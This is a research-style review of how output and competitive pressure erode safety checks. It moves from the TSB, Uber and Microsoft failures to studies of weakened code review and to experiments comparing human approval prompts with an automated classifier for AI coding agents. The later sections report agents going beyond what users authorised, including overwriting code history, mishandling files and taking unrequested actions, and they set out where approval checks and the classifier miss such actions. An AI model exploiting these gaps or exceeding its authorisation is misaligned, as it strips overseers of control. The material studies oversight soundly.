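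The pressure came mainly from TSB's owner, Sabadell, which had told investors that the move would save about £160 million a year. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes Slaughter and May, which described a single-weekend migration as "the fastest, cheapest and least complex way to proceed". Regulation added to the pressure in January 2018, when TSB learned that it had to migrate by June to keep its existing method of calculating how much capital it needed. Lower costs would have helped a small bank compete with large ones, but the PRA's summary of the causes lists failings in planning, testing, governance and supplier oversight and does not mention rivals.

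A rough calculation shows why a firm might go ahead even without a rival. The PRA told TSB that if it missed its dates in April and May, it would have to wait until at least August. At £160 million a year, a four-month delay would have cost about £53 million. The failure cost £330 million, so waiting was worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of such a failure by more than 16 percentage points. This leaves out the cost to customers and the change in capital rules. TSB could see the saving from going ahead in a budget, but nobody there had an estimate of the risk.

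The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, reports that the two regulators fined TSB a combined £48.65 million. The PRA also fined the former chief information officer £81,620, partly because he had not properly considered whether to investigate further before assuring the board that the supplier was ready. TSB brought its IT operations under its own control.

### Safeguards removed for a reason

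Uber and Microsoft each had a working safeguard and dropped it for a reason that made some sense at the time. Uber had been testing self-driving cars with two people on board, but cut this to one in late 2017. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The operator, whose job was to take over in such a situation, had been looking at a phone for much of the trip.

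Uber explained that the second operator's task had been to make notes on each human intervention, and that staff could do this afterwards from the car's records. But a colleague in the next seat also watches the road and discourages the driver from watching television, though nobody had written these functions into the job description. The NTSB found that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a layer of protection. A firm that replaces a human code reviewer can make the same mistake if it tests the machine only on the reviewer's official duties.

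The crash also involved habituation, which the NTSB calls automation complacency when a person is supervising a machine. The agency named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber could have detected the operator's phone use from in-car recordings, but supervisors rarely looked at them.

The evidence of competition is stronger at Uber than at Knight or TSB, although it comes from journalism rather than the official investigation. Daisuke Wakabayashi reported in *The New York Times* in March 2018 that Uber's testers were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo, Google's sister company, averaged about 5,600. They were also under pressure to prepare for a visit by the chief executive and to launch a driverless service by the end of the year. His reporting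 does not establish that either competition from Waymo or Uber's internal targets led the company to remove the second operator, and Uber's own explanation would apply even without Waymo.

Uber stopped its tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each car. It settled with members of the victim's family and sold the self-driving division in 2020. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

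Microsoft stopped replacing the cryptographic keys for its consumer accounts in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, according to a 2024 report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. Cloud services use these secret keys to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, and replacing the keys regularly limits the damage if someone steals one. Microsoft also set up no alert for aging keys. A key from 2016 therefore still worked in 2023, when hackers linked to the Chinese government used it to forge passes. A second flaw let the forged passes open business and government accounts. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*. The board could not establish how they had obtained the key.

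The recorded pressure was to keep the service running. Stopping a procedure that causes outages is reasonable for a few weeks, but Microsoft left the resulting gap open for two years. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes the board's broader conclusion that the company's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), who served on the board, names decisions that gave security a low priority as a root cause. The board also advised Microsoft to consider postponing new features until security had improved, which implies that feature and security work drew on the same engineers and budgets.

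Competition is a poor explanation here, because other large cloud providers sold to the same customers and the board found that they had security controls Microsoft lacked. Too little competition may even have contributed, since a government department that depends on Microsoft's software cannot easily switch to another supplier. Microsoft expanded its Secure Future Initiative, linked part of its executives' pay to security and told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

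### Fast teams that were also stable

For years before AI agents, DORA, which Google now runs, found that teams that released software more often had fewer failures, which suggests that speed does not generally wear down safety. In its 2019 survey, the best-performing group released software 208 times as often as the worst-performing group, and its changes failed one-seventh as often. The usual explanation is that frequent releases are small. An engineer can read a small change properly, find a fault in it quickly and reverse it without disturbing much else.

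TSB fits this explanation well, because it put more than two years of work into one irreversible weekend. Moving 50,000 customers at a time would have exposed the same faults on a much smaller scale, although TSB believed a staged move would be costly and hard to arrange with Lloyds. CrowdStrike fits the explanation badly, because its updates were small and frequent, and one still crashed millions of computers because it went everywhere at once. Small changes are safer only if the firm can also limit how far each one spreads before it discovers a fault.

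The survey is imperfect evidence because respondents described their own teams, and because DORA grouped teams by speed and stability together, so the best group was bound to do well overall. The absence of a large group of fast but unstable teams in 2019 is more informative. But the pattern did not hold every year. In *Accelerate* (2018), which presents the earlier surveys, Forsgren, Humble and Kim report that in 2016 the middle group had more failed changes than the slowest one. They suggest that teams may go through an unstable period while modernising their systems. Firms that have just adopted agents could be in a similar position.

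*Accelerate* also reports that teams needing approval from an outside manager or committee were slower, and their changes failed no less often. Teams that reviewed each other's work within the team, or had no approval process, did better on delivery. This supports removing distant committees that cannot study the code, but it is much weaker support for removing review by people who know the code, especially since the teams without formal approval may have had excellent tests.

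*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes Google's method for deciding when a team should slow its releases. The team first sets a reliability target, for example that 99.9% of requests should succeed. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget, so a service with 10 million requests in a quarter can fail 10,000 of them. If a bad release causes 4,000 failures, the team has 6,000 left. When none are left, it stops releasing new features until reliability recovers. This gives developers who want to release quickly a reason to keep any check that prevents failures, because each failure brings them closer to having to stop.

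Error budgets apply the remedy that Rasmussen considered most promising, which was to make the limit visible so that people could work near it without crossing it by accident. With an error budget, everyone can see how much margin is left. He argued that the alternatives were weaker because people tend to use up a wider safety margin, and safety campaigns work only as long as somebody maintains them.

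Error budgets work for harms that are frequent, measurable and roughly equal in size. A target of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of complete failure in a 30-day month. Knight's disaster lasted 45 minutes, so it would have exceeded a time-based budget by only about two minutes. The Microsoft intrusion would not have counted against the budget at all, because logins with forged credentials register as successful. A firm also chooses its own target and can lower it. An error budget therefore protects checks better against impatience inside a firm than against a competitor that persuades the whole market to accept less reliable software.

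### The problem with choosing cases by their failures

All five firms are in this section because something went badly wrong, which limits what their histories can prove. Suppose 200 firms each launch a large system, 160 of them under a tight deadline, and 5% of both groups fail. Someone who studied only the ten failures would find tight deadlines in eight of them, or 80%, even though the deadlines made no difference. If tight deadlines doubled the risk of failure, the share would be 16 of 18, or 89%. Five cases are too few to tell 80% from 89%. The same problem affects any list of failures at firms that use agents, including Amazon's outages.

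Accident reports alone also can't show how dangerous it is to skip a check. Rasmussen observed that people almost never follow written procedures to the letter, even in nuclear power stations, so an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule after an accident. Many brokers in 2012 may have installed code without a second technician checking it and lost nothing. Their experience would show how dangerous the practice was, but regulators had no reason to record it.

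The sample also leaves out firms that were right to drop a check. If a company replaces a weekly approval meeting with automated tests and then has fewer faults, there is no accident to investigate. Because the selected failures are large, they provide little evidence about a gradual rise in minor faults, which may be the more common result of hurried review.

Documents written before a failure are less likely to be distorted by hindsight. TSB's planners called their schedule "right-to-left" in 2015, and the PRA warned about cut corners nine months before the migration. Such documents can show that pressure weakened a check in one firm. To find out how common that is, researchers need routine records from firms that had no disaster, such as how long reviewers spent on each change and how many changes nobody read.

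## Company and repository records of code review as output rose

Services such as GitHub routinely log who submitted each pull request, who reviewed it, what the reviewer wrote and how long the change waited. Researchers have used these logs to study a company that told its engineers to double their output, and 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' work on public projects. Faros, a software vendor, has published figures from about 4,000 teams. In all three sets of records, changes received less review, but the records conflict on whether the software got worse.

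### A firm that told its engineers to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company e-mailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what followed, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, unnamed in the paper, sells a customer-support platform, employs several hundred engineers and sets no limit on their use of AI tools. By the end of the period, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

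He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Simply comparing engineers who used AI with those who did not would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive. If a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use an AI tool, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22, the method credits the tool with roughly four of the six extra pull requests, since the other two would probably have come anyway. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and this one is "staggered" because developers adopted AI in different months.

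The method assumes that adopters' output would have changed in the same way as their colleagues' if they had not started using AI. The records support this, because adopters' output was not growing faster than their colleagues' in the months before they adopted. But if a developer began using AI and working longer hours in the same month, the method would count the effect of the longer hours as an effect of AI.

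A developer's output rose by about 12% on first using AI and kept rising with use, reaching an estimated 1.5 times its starting level by April 2026. The firm-wide average rose further, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 among users and non-users of AI alike, so the method cannot separate the possible effects of better models, automated review and pressure from the target. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

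The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers apparently did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the added code was, and agents may simply write longer code than people do.

### How review changed at the same firm

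The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

The total tripled, so these percentages alone don't show how much reviewing people still did. The table converts them into approximate counts, with the total before the target set to 100 pull requests.

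| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by a person, without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by a machine (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before and commented on two-thirds more, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the period, while silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. It looks as if each reviewer had a fixed amount of careful attention and approved the remaining changes without it. But some silent approvals may have come from reviewers who read the change and found nothing wrong.

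The order of events suggests how human review declined. Automated review overtook human review in coverage within months of the announcement. Through 2025, changes arrived faster than people could review them, and delays grew until the slowest tenth took at least about 66 hours from first commit to completion. The average wait shortened in early 2026 because the company let more changes skip human review, some of them through automatic approval. Reviewers had not become faster. Among changes that received a human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours, compared with 63 before the rise in output.

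This decline affected all code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to receive a human review and drew about 9% more comments. A shortage of reviewers' time is therefore a more likely cause than a special trust in agents.

Reverts, in which a team undoes a merged change, did not rise as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts do not capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. A flat rate still means more reverts in total when output rises. With AI use at its April 2026 level, there were about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as there would otherwise have been.

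The flat rate could also mean that automated reviews adequately replaced the missing human ones. At least half of the changes that no person reviewed in April 2026 had an automated review. But the study did not compare automated reviewers with people on the same changes, so it cannot show whether they catch the same faults.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that code changes per developer rose 51% in a year while the share that received a timely review fell. Meta's system scores each change for risk, has an AI model review those that look safe, and merges the ones that pass, without human review. By the time of the paper, it had merged more than 331,000 changes. Changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the production incident rate.

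These figures are encouraging but do not show that the machine reviews as well as a person. The system selects changes that look safe, which should fail less often whoever reviews them. A fair test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to human or machine review. Meta also relaxed the risk limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th, which raised the share of changes the system approved to 60%. The results may justify this, but in Rasmussen's model, safety margins also shrink when a firm relaxes its limits after each good result.

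### Reviewers who approve more over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether people approve more of agents' work as they see more of it. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The group had 11,429 reviews in total, mostly from the first seven months of 2025. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths.

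Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They requested corrections in 5.6% of reviews, down from 11.2%, and made 0.79 comments on specific lines per review, down from 1.01. Comparing the first and last tenths shows the change at its largest. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

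Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written changes in the same repositories. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' changes. This makes it unlikely that reviewers had become more lenient about all changes. However, the comparison is between monthly averages, and too few people reviewed enough changes in both periods to show how individual reviewers changed.

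The paper considers three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have stopped looking closely out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also reduced their comments most.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if they read as carefully as before. Improvements in the agents would also explain why approval rose for agents' changes but not for people's. The paper analyses four agents separately, and all four received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues acknowledge having no direct measure of code quality.

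Some of their results suggest that better agents are not the whole explanation. Approval tracked a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas a better agent should have raised approval equally among new and experienced reviewers. But experience and date rise together for every reviewer, and the typical person contributed only 17 reviews, too few to separate the two effects well. The changes stayed about the same size, so agents were probably not winning approval by submitting smaller ones.

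Reviewers may also have become better at using agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which people recorded as reviewers of agents' changes were often directing the agent rather than independently judging its work. If they learn with experience to write clearer instructions, the agent's changes will improve and the higher approval rate will be deserved.

The backlog explanation also has some support, since the median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This figure includes both waiting and reading, so reviewers may be leaving a change for half a day and then approving it in a minute. A backlog and habituation could also work together, because a reviewer with 30 changes waiting has more reason to trust a familiar author.

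Researchers could separate these explanations by planting known faults in agents' changes and checking whether reviewers miss more of them over time. The same question arises for people who answer approval prompts. Agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so the approval rates are out of date. Habituation would matter more now, because better agents produce longer runs of faultless changes.

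Other records suggest that open projects have since restored some of their checks. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent-written changes merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. But projects can return to reviewing most changes while giving each line less attention. In open-source AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the share of changes reviewed held steady at about 80% for those with no sign of AI use, while comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half from their early 2024 level. Wordier code may explain part of that fall.

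### Incidents in the Faros data

Reverts and comments are indirect signs of quality, and customers care more about whether the software works. Faros sells a platform that collects data from firms' development and incident-tracking systems, so it can count failures in live software. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (Faros, 2026) uses data from 22,000 developers over the two years to March 2026. For each team, it compares the two quarters in which the fewest developers used AI with the two in which the most did.

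In the high-use quarters, teams merged 31.3% more pull requests without any human or automated review. Incidents per pull request were 242.7% higher, and the median time in review was more than five times as long. Faros concludes that AI-written code is reaching users before it is ready. It also found that good engineering practices did not protect teams, contrary to DORA's survey finding that strong foundations help firms benefit from AI.

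This is a before-and-after comparison without a control group. The quarters with the most AI use usually come later, so the comparison also includes anything else that changed over time, such as staff cuts, new products or better recording of incidents. He et al. could subtract such changes by looking at coworkers in the same months, but Faros could not. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026), an article from a software training company, adds that Faros does not trace incidents to individual changes. So a rise in incidents per pull request does not mean that each pull request became that much more dangerous, although Faros describes it that way.

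The incident figures are also hard to reconcile. Faros reports 57.9% more incidents per month and 16.2% more merged pull requests per developer. With the same number of developers, incidents per pull request would rise by about 36%, but Faros reports 243%. The larger figure would require the number of pull requests to fall by more than half. Faros does not explain the difference, but averaging percentage changes across teams could produce it. For example, if nine teams have 20 incidents each in both periods and a tenth goes from one to ten, the average change is 90%, although total incidents rise by only 5%.

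The 31.3% rise in unreviewed merges is also hard to interpret, because Faros does not give the starting level. If it is a rise in the share of all merges, that share could have gone from 2% to 2.6% or from 30% to 39%, which would call for very different responses. If it is a rise in the number of unreviewed merges, some of it comes from merging more changes.

Faros also has a commercial interest in the result. Its report advises against responding with more reviewers and stricter gates. It recommends that firms instead monitor their engineering data and give agents better information and controls, which Faros sells products to do. This is a reason to check its method, but it doesn't prove that its numbers are wrong. The report notes some limitations, including that high deletion rates might reflect useful cleaning of old code.

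Faros has since reported a much smaller rise in incidents per change. *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), its analysis of the most recent 12 months, found that incidents per pull request rose 14.5%, while monthly incidents rose 125.4% and merges without review rose 76.3%. These incident figures are easier to reconcile, because they fit a near-doubling of merged changes, with each change only slightly more likely to coincide with an incident.

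Unreviewed merges rose faster in the newer data than in the older report, but incidents per change rose much less. This weakens the most obvious explanation for the older report's rise in incidents per change, that teams skipped review. Better agents or better tests may have made up for the missing reviews. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), a newsletter with data from the testing company CircleCI, also reports that the success rate of automated builds and tests on firms' main code has recovered from a five-year low.

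### Why incidents rose while reverts stayed flat

The Faros results and the mandate study measure different outcomes, so they do not contradict each other. Engineers usually revert a change when they notice the fault quickly and can remove the change cleanly. An incident is a failure in live software. It may have several causes, and engineers often repair it by writing new code. If an engineer at the online shop from earlier discovered double charges a month after release, other changes would by then depend on the faulty one. The engineer would probably add a fix, so the shop would have an incident but no revert.

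Both results could occur at the same firm. Suppose it merges 1,000 changes a month, reverts 20 of them and has two incidents. After adopting agents, it merges 3,000, reverts 60 and has 18 incidents. The revert rate is still 2%, but incidents per change have tripled. Because they did not have incident records, He and colleagues would have seen no deterioration at such a firm.

The comparisons also differ. He and colleagues used other developers at the firm as controls when they tested whether adopting AI raised a developer's revert rate, but for the firm as a whole they too could only follow the rate over time. Their controls would not have helped detect a problem in the shared review process. If weaker review let more faults through for everyone, it would have affected both users and non-users of AI, and comparing the two groups would have cancelled out the damage.

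The samples differ as well. The mandate study covers one company with generous budgets and much recent code, where machines came to review 84% of pull requests. Faros covers thousands of teams, and in its first 2026 report AI agents reviewed only 25% of pull requests. A firm that adds automated review as quickly as it adds agents may avoid failures that others have. *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026) describes such a case at the credit-card company Imprint, where engineers merge four times as many pull requests as two years earlier and incidents fell by 42% from one half-year to the next. This is one firm's account of its own success, but it shows that incidents do not have to rise with output.

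Faros' newer figures make the two accounts easier to reconcile, because a 14.5% rise in incidents per change is small enough to be consistent with flat reverts at many firms. The total number of incidents still matters, since people whose payments fail are harmed even if thousands of other changes worked.

### Targets, workload and rivals

In the mandate study, the company set an internal numerical target with a deadline and a measure that gave no credit for review, then let a growing share of changes bypass human reviewers. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* argues more generally that developers with incentives to maximise output are likely to accept AI-written code without rigorous review. But the company's target applied to all engineers from the same day, so He and colleagues had no comparison group and could not separate the target's effect on review from the effect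 of having three times as many changes to read.

Volume alone can reduce review. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes Apache DataFusion, an open-source database project whose open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. One account submitted 12 in under three hours. Lamb had believed that anyone who made the effort to contribute deserved a proper review, but he could no longer keep up. Although no manager had set them an output target, the maintainers began to put only as much effort into a review as the contributor had put into the pull request.

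Automated review does not necessarily remove this pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) examined, through a survey and interviews, whether developers who used AI for review had less trouble with the volume of changes. The results did not support the idea that AI review solves the problem. However, overwhelmed developers may be more likely to turn to AI, which would hide some of its benefit.

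None of the three main datasets isolates competition between firms. The mandate study covers a single company, so the number and strength of its rivals cannot explain differences within it. The company may have set its target because of those rivals, but its pull requests and usage logs do not record why. He and colleagues mention that other companies, including Shopify and Coinbase, have also pressed their staff to use AI. They might do this because they fear their competitors, or because they have all heard the same promises about productivity. Yu and colleagues studied individual reviewers and had no information about the markets where the reviewers' employers compete.

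Faros has data from many companies, but it standardised its measures within each company, which removed the differences between companies that a test of competition would need. A larger dataset may be more useful. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, describes a study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton of 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, with records of which AI tools each firm adopted. Researchers could use such records to test for the effect of competition if they added the number of close rivals each firm has.

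## Approval prompts: usage data and experiments on what people catch

A code reviewer usually sees an agent's work after it is finished. Someone who answers approval prompts may make dozens of decisions in an afternoon, mostly about harmless commands. The habituation suspected among code reviewers should therefore set in sooner. Agent makers can measure this because their software records the answers. Anthropic has published the most data, including an experiment in which an automated check that it sells caught far more dangerous commands than people did.

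### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users supervise each step less as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also stopped the agent mid-task more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does after one instruction.

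Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant agents more freedom but do not intervene much more often. Some of the rise in interruptions is probably because users without prompts have to interrupt the agent to stop it, while users in manual mode can refuse a prompt. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

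The figures also compare different groups of people. They cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

When prompts do appear, people nearly always approve them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an approval rate of 97%, compared with 93% in Anthropic's article of March 2026. But a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user approves 97. The automated reviewer in OpenAI's rival product, Codex, does not get tired, yet it approves 99.1% of the requests it examines, OpenAI staff report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026).

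Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which Anthropic offers as evidence that they examine plans more closely than commands. Users may also have stronger opinions about plans than about commands. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Rejecting a plan can also just mean asking for another draft, since Anthropic's documentation gives the alternative to approval as continuing to plan and telling the agent what to change.

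Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some shell commands (instructions to the operating system) in advance. Some of these rules restrict almost nothing. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program it writes in Python. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic had this rule.

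Some sessions that bypass prompts may run in sandboxes, so bypassing is not always dangerous. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. All 290 reports describe something that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often bypassing prompts leads to harm.

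Usage records also can't show why people approve so readily, because an approval looks the same in the record whatever the reason for it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure rather than growing trust.

### How auto mode replaces the person

In Claude Code's auto mode, an AI model called a classifier makes most of the user's decisions about which actions to allow or block. Actions that can do little harm skip the classifier, such as searching files or editing them inside the project, where engineers can inspect and reverse the changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

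Anthropic described the classifier in March 2026 as having two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking, so it stops 8.5% of harmless actions. The second reviews whatever the first blocked, using longer reasoning. In a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

Adding the second stage also lets through more harmful actions. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%, or about nine actions. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to get about one-twentieth as many false alarms. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

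In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's history. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. Because people had already caught some of them, the sample can't show whether the classifier does better than people.

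Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, a week after Anthropic announced the change. According to Anthropic's documentation, newer versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, including Enterprise, except in organisations with Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Anthropic warns in the documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

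### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The main evidence behind the new default is an experiment that compared the classifier with people on the same commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it caused no harm because only the text had changed.

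Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A firm that relied on the classifier alone would have stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Also requiring a person's approval would have raised that to 943, or 89.6%, but would have brought back all the interruptions. For a firm that relied on human approval alone, adding the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6%.

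People also refused only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed (six of 116), compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the two checks had failed independently, people would have caught about 16 of the missed commands, but some were probably hard for either check to recognize as harmful.

People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the later group may have contained more of them unless the vendor randomized the position of the dangerous command. Even early in a session, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue is not the main reason for the low overall rate.

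The testers had no competitors and, as far as the published account shows, no target for merged changes. Their poor performance is evidence that human approval can fail without competitive pressure, although paid testers may have hurried for other reasons.

### Whether the result applies to careful review

Anthropic aimed to compare auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, which is a much lower standard than careful review. The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, and an engineer at the online shop might look harder at a command that could delete the shop's orders. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

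The test commands probably favored the classifier because they were clearly dangerous, whereas classifiers struggle most when it is unclear whether the user has consented. The experiment also did not measure false alarms. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands, so the 89% should be read alongside a false-alarm rate, and the 0.4% rate comes from an earlier version and a different set of actions. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the test, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even so, the gap of 75 percentage points is too large for these objections to explain easily, at least when people approve prompts out of habit.

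Two independent experiments found that people can do considerably better. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent puts the full invoice data in a file and asks permission to send it. A conventional prompt shows an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. The redesigned prompt quotes the user's restriction, names the exact action and states that the file came from the full data, with links to the evidence.

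People with the conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests, and those with the redesigned prompt approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log of the agent's earlier steps reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further drop from reorganising the same facts may have been due to chance. People with the redesigned prompt also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, 86% instead of 92%.

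The better prompt takes longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, so 100 decisions would take about 55 minutes instead of 27. A firm could accept the delay for a few consequential actions a day but probably not for every shell command.

In the other experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond the assistant's instructions. People who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of those seven.

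Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Users approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful even though the task did not include it. The result still matters for auto mode, because a hasty user can approve an action that the classifier has blocked.

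Yan also tested standing rules. People chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent acted, and they then usually approved. This group stopped about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group asked to approve every action.

| Experiment | Unsafe or unauthorised requests | Share that people stopped |
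|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in each session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, redesigned prompt | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

People did better than 13.6% in short sessions where a large share of the requests were bad, so that figure is not a fixed limit on human ability. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that these conditions were the reason. Real coding sessions are probably closer to Anthropic's experiment, with many prompts and very few dangerous ones.

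Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, among sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent safer work.

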